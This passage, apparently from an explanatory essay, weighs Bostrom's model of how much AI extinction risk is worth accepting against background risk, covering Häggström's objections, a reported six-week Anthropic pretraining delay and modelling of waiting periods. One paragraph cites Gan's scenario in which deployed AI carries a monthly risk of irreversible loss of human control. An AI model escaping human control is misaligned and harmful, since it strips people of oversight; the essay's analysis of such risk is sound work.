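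In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being, even though many of them also care about future generations. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The paper that presents the model also never mentions consent, which Häggström thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a gamble.

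Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which he can promote a bold conclusion and then retreat to a modest one when attacked. The paper does say that it considers only existing people and doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to an online version, Bostrom adds that he had planned to analyse extinction risk too, but that this "might never get done".

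These objections don't change Bostrom's arithmetic, but they show how much the result depends on whom the model counts. With λ at 10%, the threshold is 19% if only the lifespans of existing people matter and 0.9% if only humanity's survival matters, at the middle rate. Bostrom also notes that the risk in the formula could stand for the share of people who die, and Jones's planner treats the two as equivalent. Under the model, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be acceptable if the rest lived for 1,400 years.

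### The cost of a six-week delay

The AI company Anthropic provided a real case in November 2026. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the time would go mainly into improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

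If the six-week delay postponed an AI that would have ended all other extinction risks, it would add about 0.01 percentage points of background risk at the middle rate, or 1 in 9,700. To be worthwhile, the delay has to reduce AI risk by at least as much. With AI risk and λ both at 10%, six weeks of progress would reduce AI risk by 0.11 points, eleven times the added background risk. The true benefit may be smaller, because the work covers one company's model while its competitors carry on.

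The cost is probably smaller too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since other research continues. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both lengths through the same group's model. The added background risks are:

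| Measure | Delay to advanced AI | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay, as modelled | 2–3 days | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 1 in 8.6 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Training delay, if fully effective | 42 days | 1 in 7.6 million | 1 in 9,700 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,600 |

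About 7 million people die in six weeks, which is more than the roughly 800,000 expected deaths among existing people from a 1 in 9,700 chance of extinction. But an AI launched six weeks earlier would save those 7 million only if it stopped nearly all deaths immediately. Bostrom expects medical gains from systems just short of AGI to come slowly, because new treatments need trials and then take time to reach most people.

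Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, and believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. Background risk does little to settle this disagreement, because even ten years of waiting would add only 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk at the middle rate. The case against a long pause therefore needs other reasons, such as the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first.

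AI that already exists could make waiting much more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the model in use at the start carries a 0.235% risk each month of an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. That is 2.8% a year, about 30 times the middle rate. A pause is still worthwhile at first, because a month of safety research prevents about 50 times as much danger as the month of waiting adds. After about 16 months of development at full speed, keeping the powerful model in use during a pause is so dangerous that pausing does more harm than good. For a decision about the *next* system, the danger from existing AI belongs in h, as do the pandemics it makes more likely.

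### Whether AI would lower the rate at all

Every calculation that counts background risk against waiting assumes that AI would remove that risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes this true by definition, since an aligned superintelligence poses no danger itself and, being superintelligent, can eliminate all other dangers. But a real system might do everything its owners ask and still fail to stop someone from releasing a virus, or its owners might ask it for better weapons.

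Growiec and Prettner note that AI could raise or lower the background danger. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems slightly weaker than AGI could control swarms of drones, spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. There are no data yet to test this.

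A modeller can at least see how much rests on the assumption. Starting from the middle rate, with no change in yearly welfare:

| What AI does to the background rate | p* at ρ = 0.1% | p* at ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 47% | 4.3% |
| Halves it | 24% | 2.2% |
| Cuts it by a tenth | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Even chance of removing it or leaving it alone | 31% | 2.2% |
| Even chance of removing it or doubling it | 22% | 0.2% |
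| Raises it by a tenth | None | None |

In the last row, the planner should refuse even a launch that carries no risk of its own, because the higher extinction rate keeps shortening the expected future after the launch. If AI might either remove the rate or double it, such a launch is worthwhile only if the probability of removal is above 26% at a ρ of 0.1%, or above 48% at a ρ of 2%. The threshold is lower for the more patient planner because a future free of extinction risk is so long that the gain from removing the rate is much larger than the loss from doubling it.

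The tolerable AI risk is also lower if the extinction rate would soon fall without AI. Suppose humanity is in a time of perils, in which the middle rate lasts one more century and the low rate follows whatever people decide about AI. An AI that brought the low rate immediately would spare humanity only one century at the middle rate. For a planner with no time preference facing a now-or-never choice, the tolerable risk then falls from 99.9% to 8.6%, which is the chance of extinction during that century.
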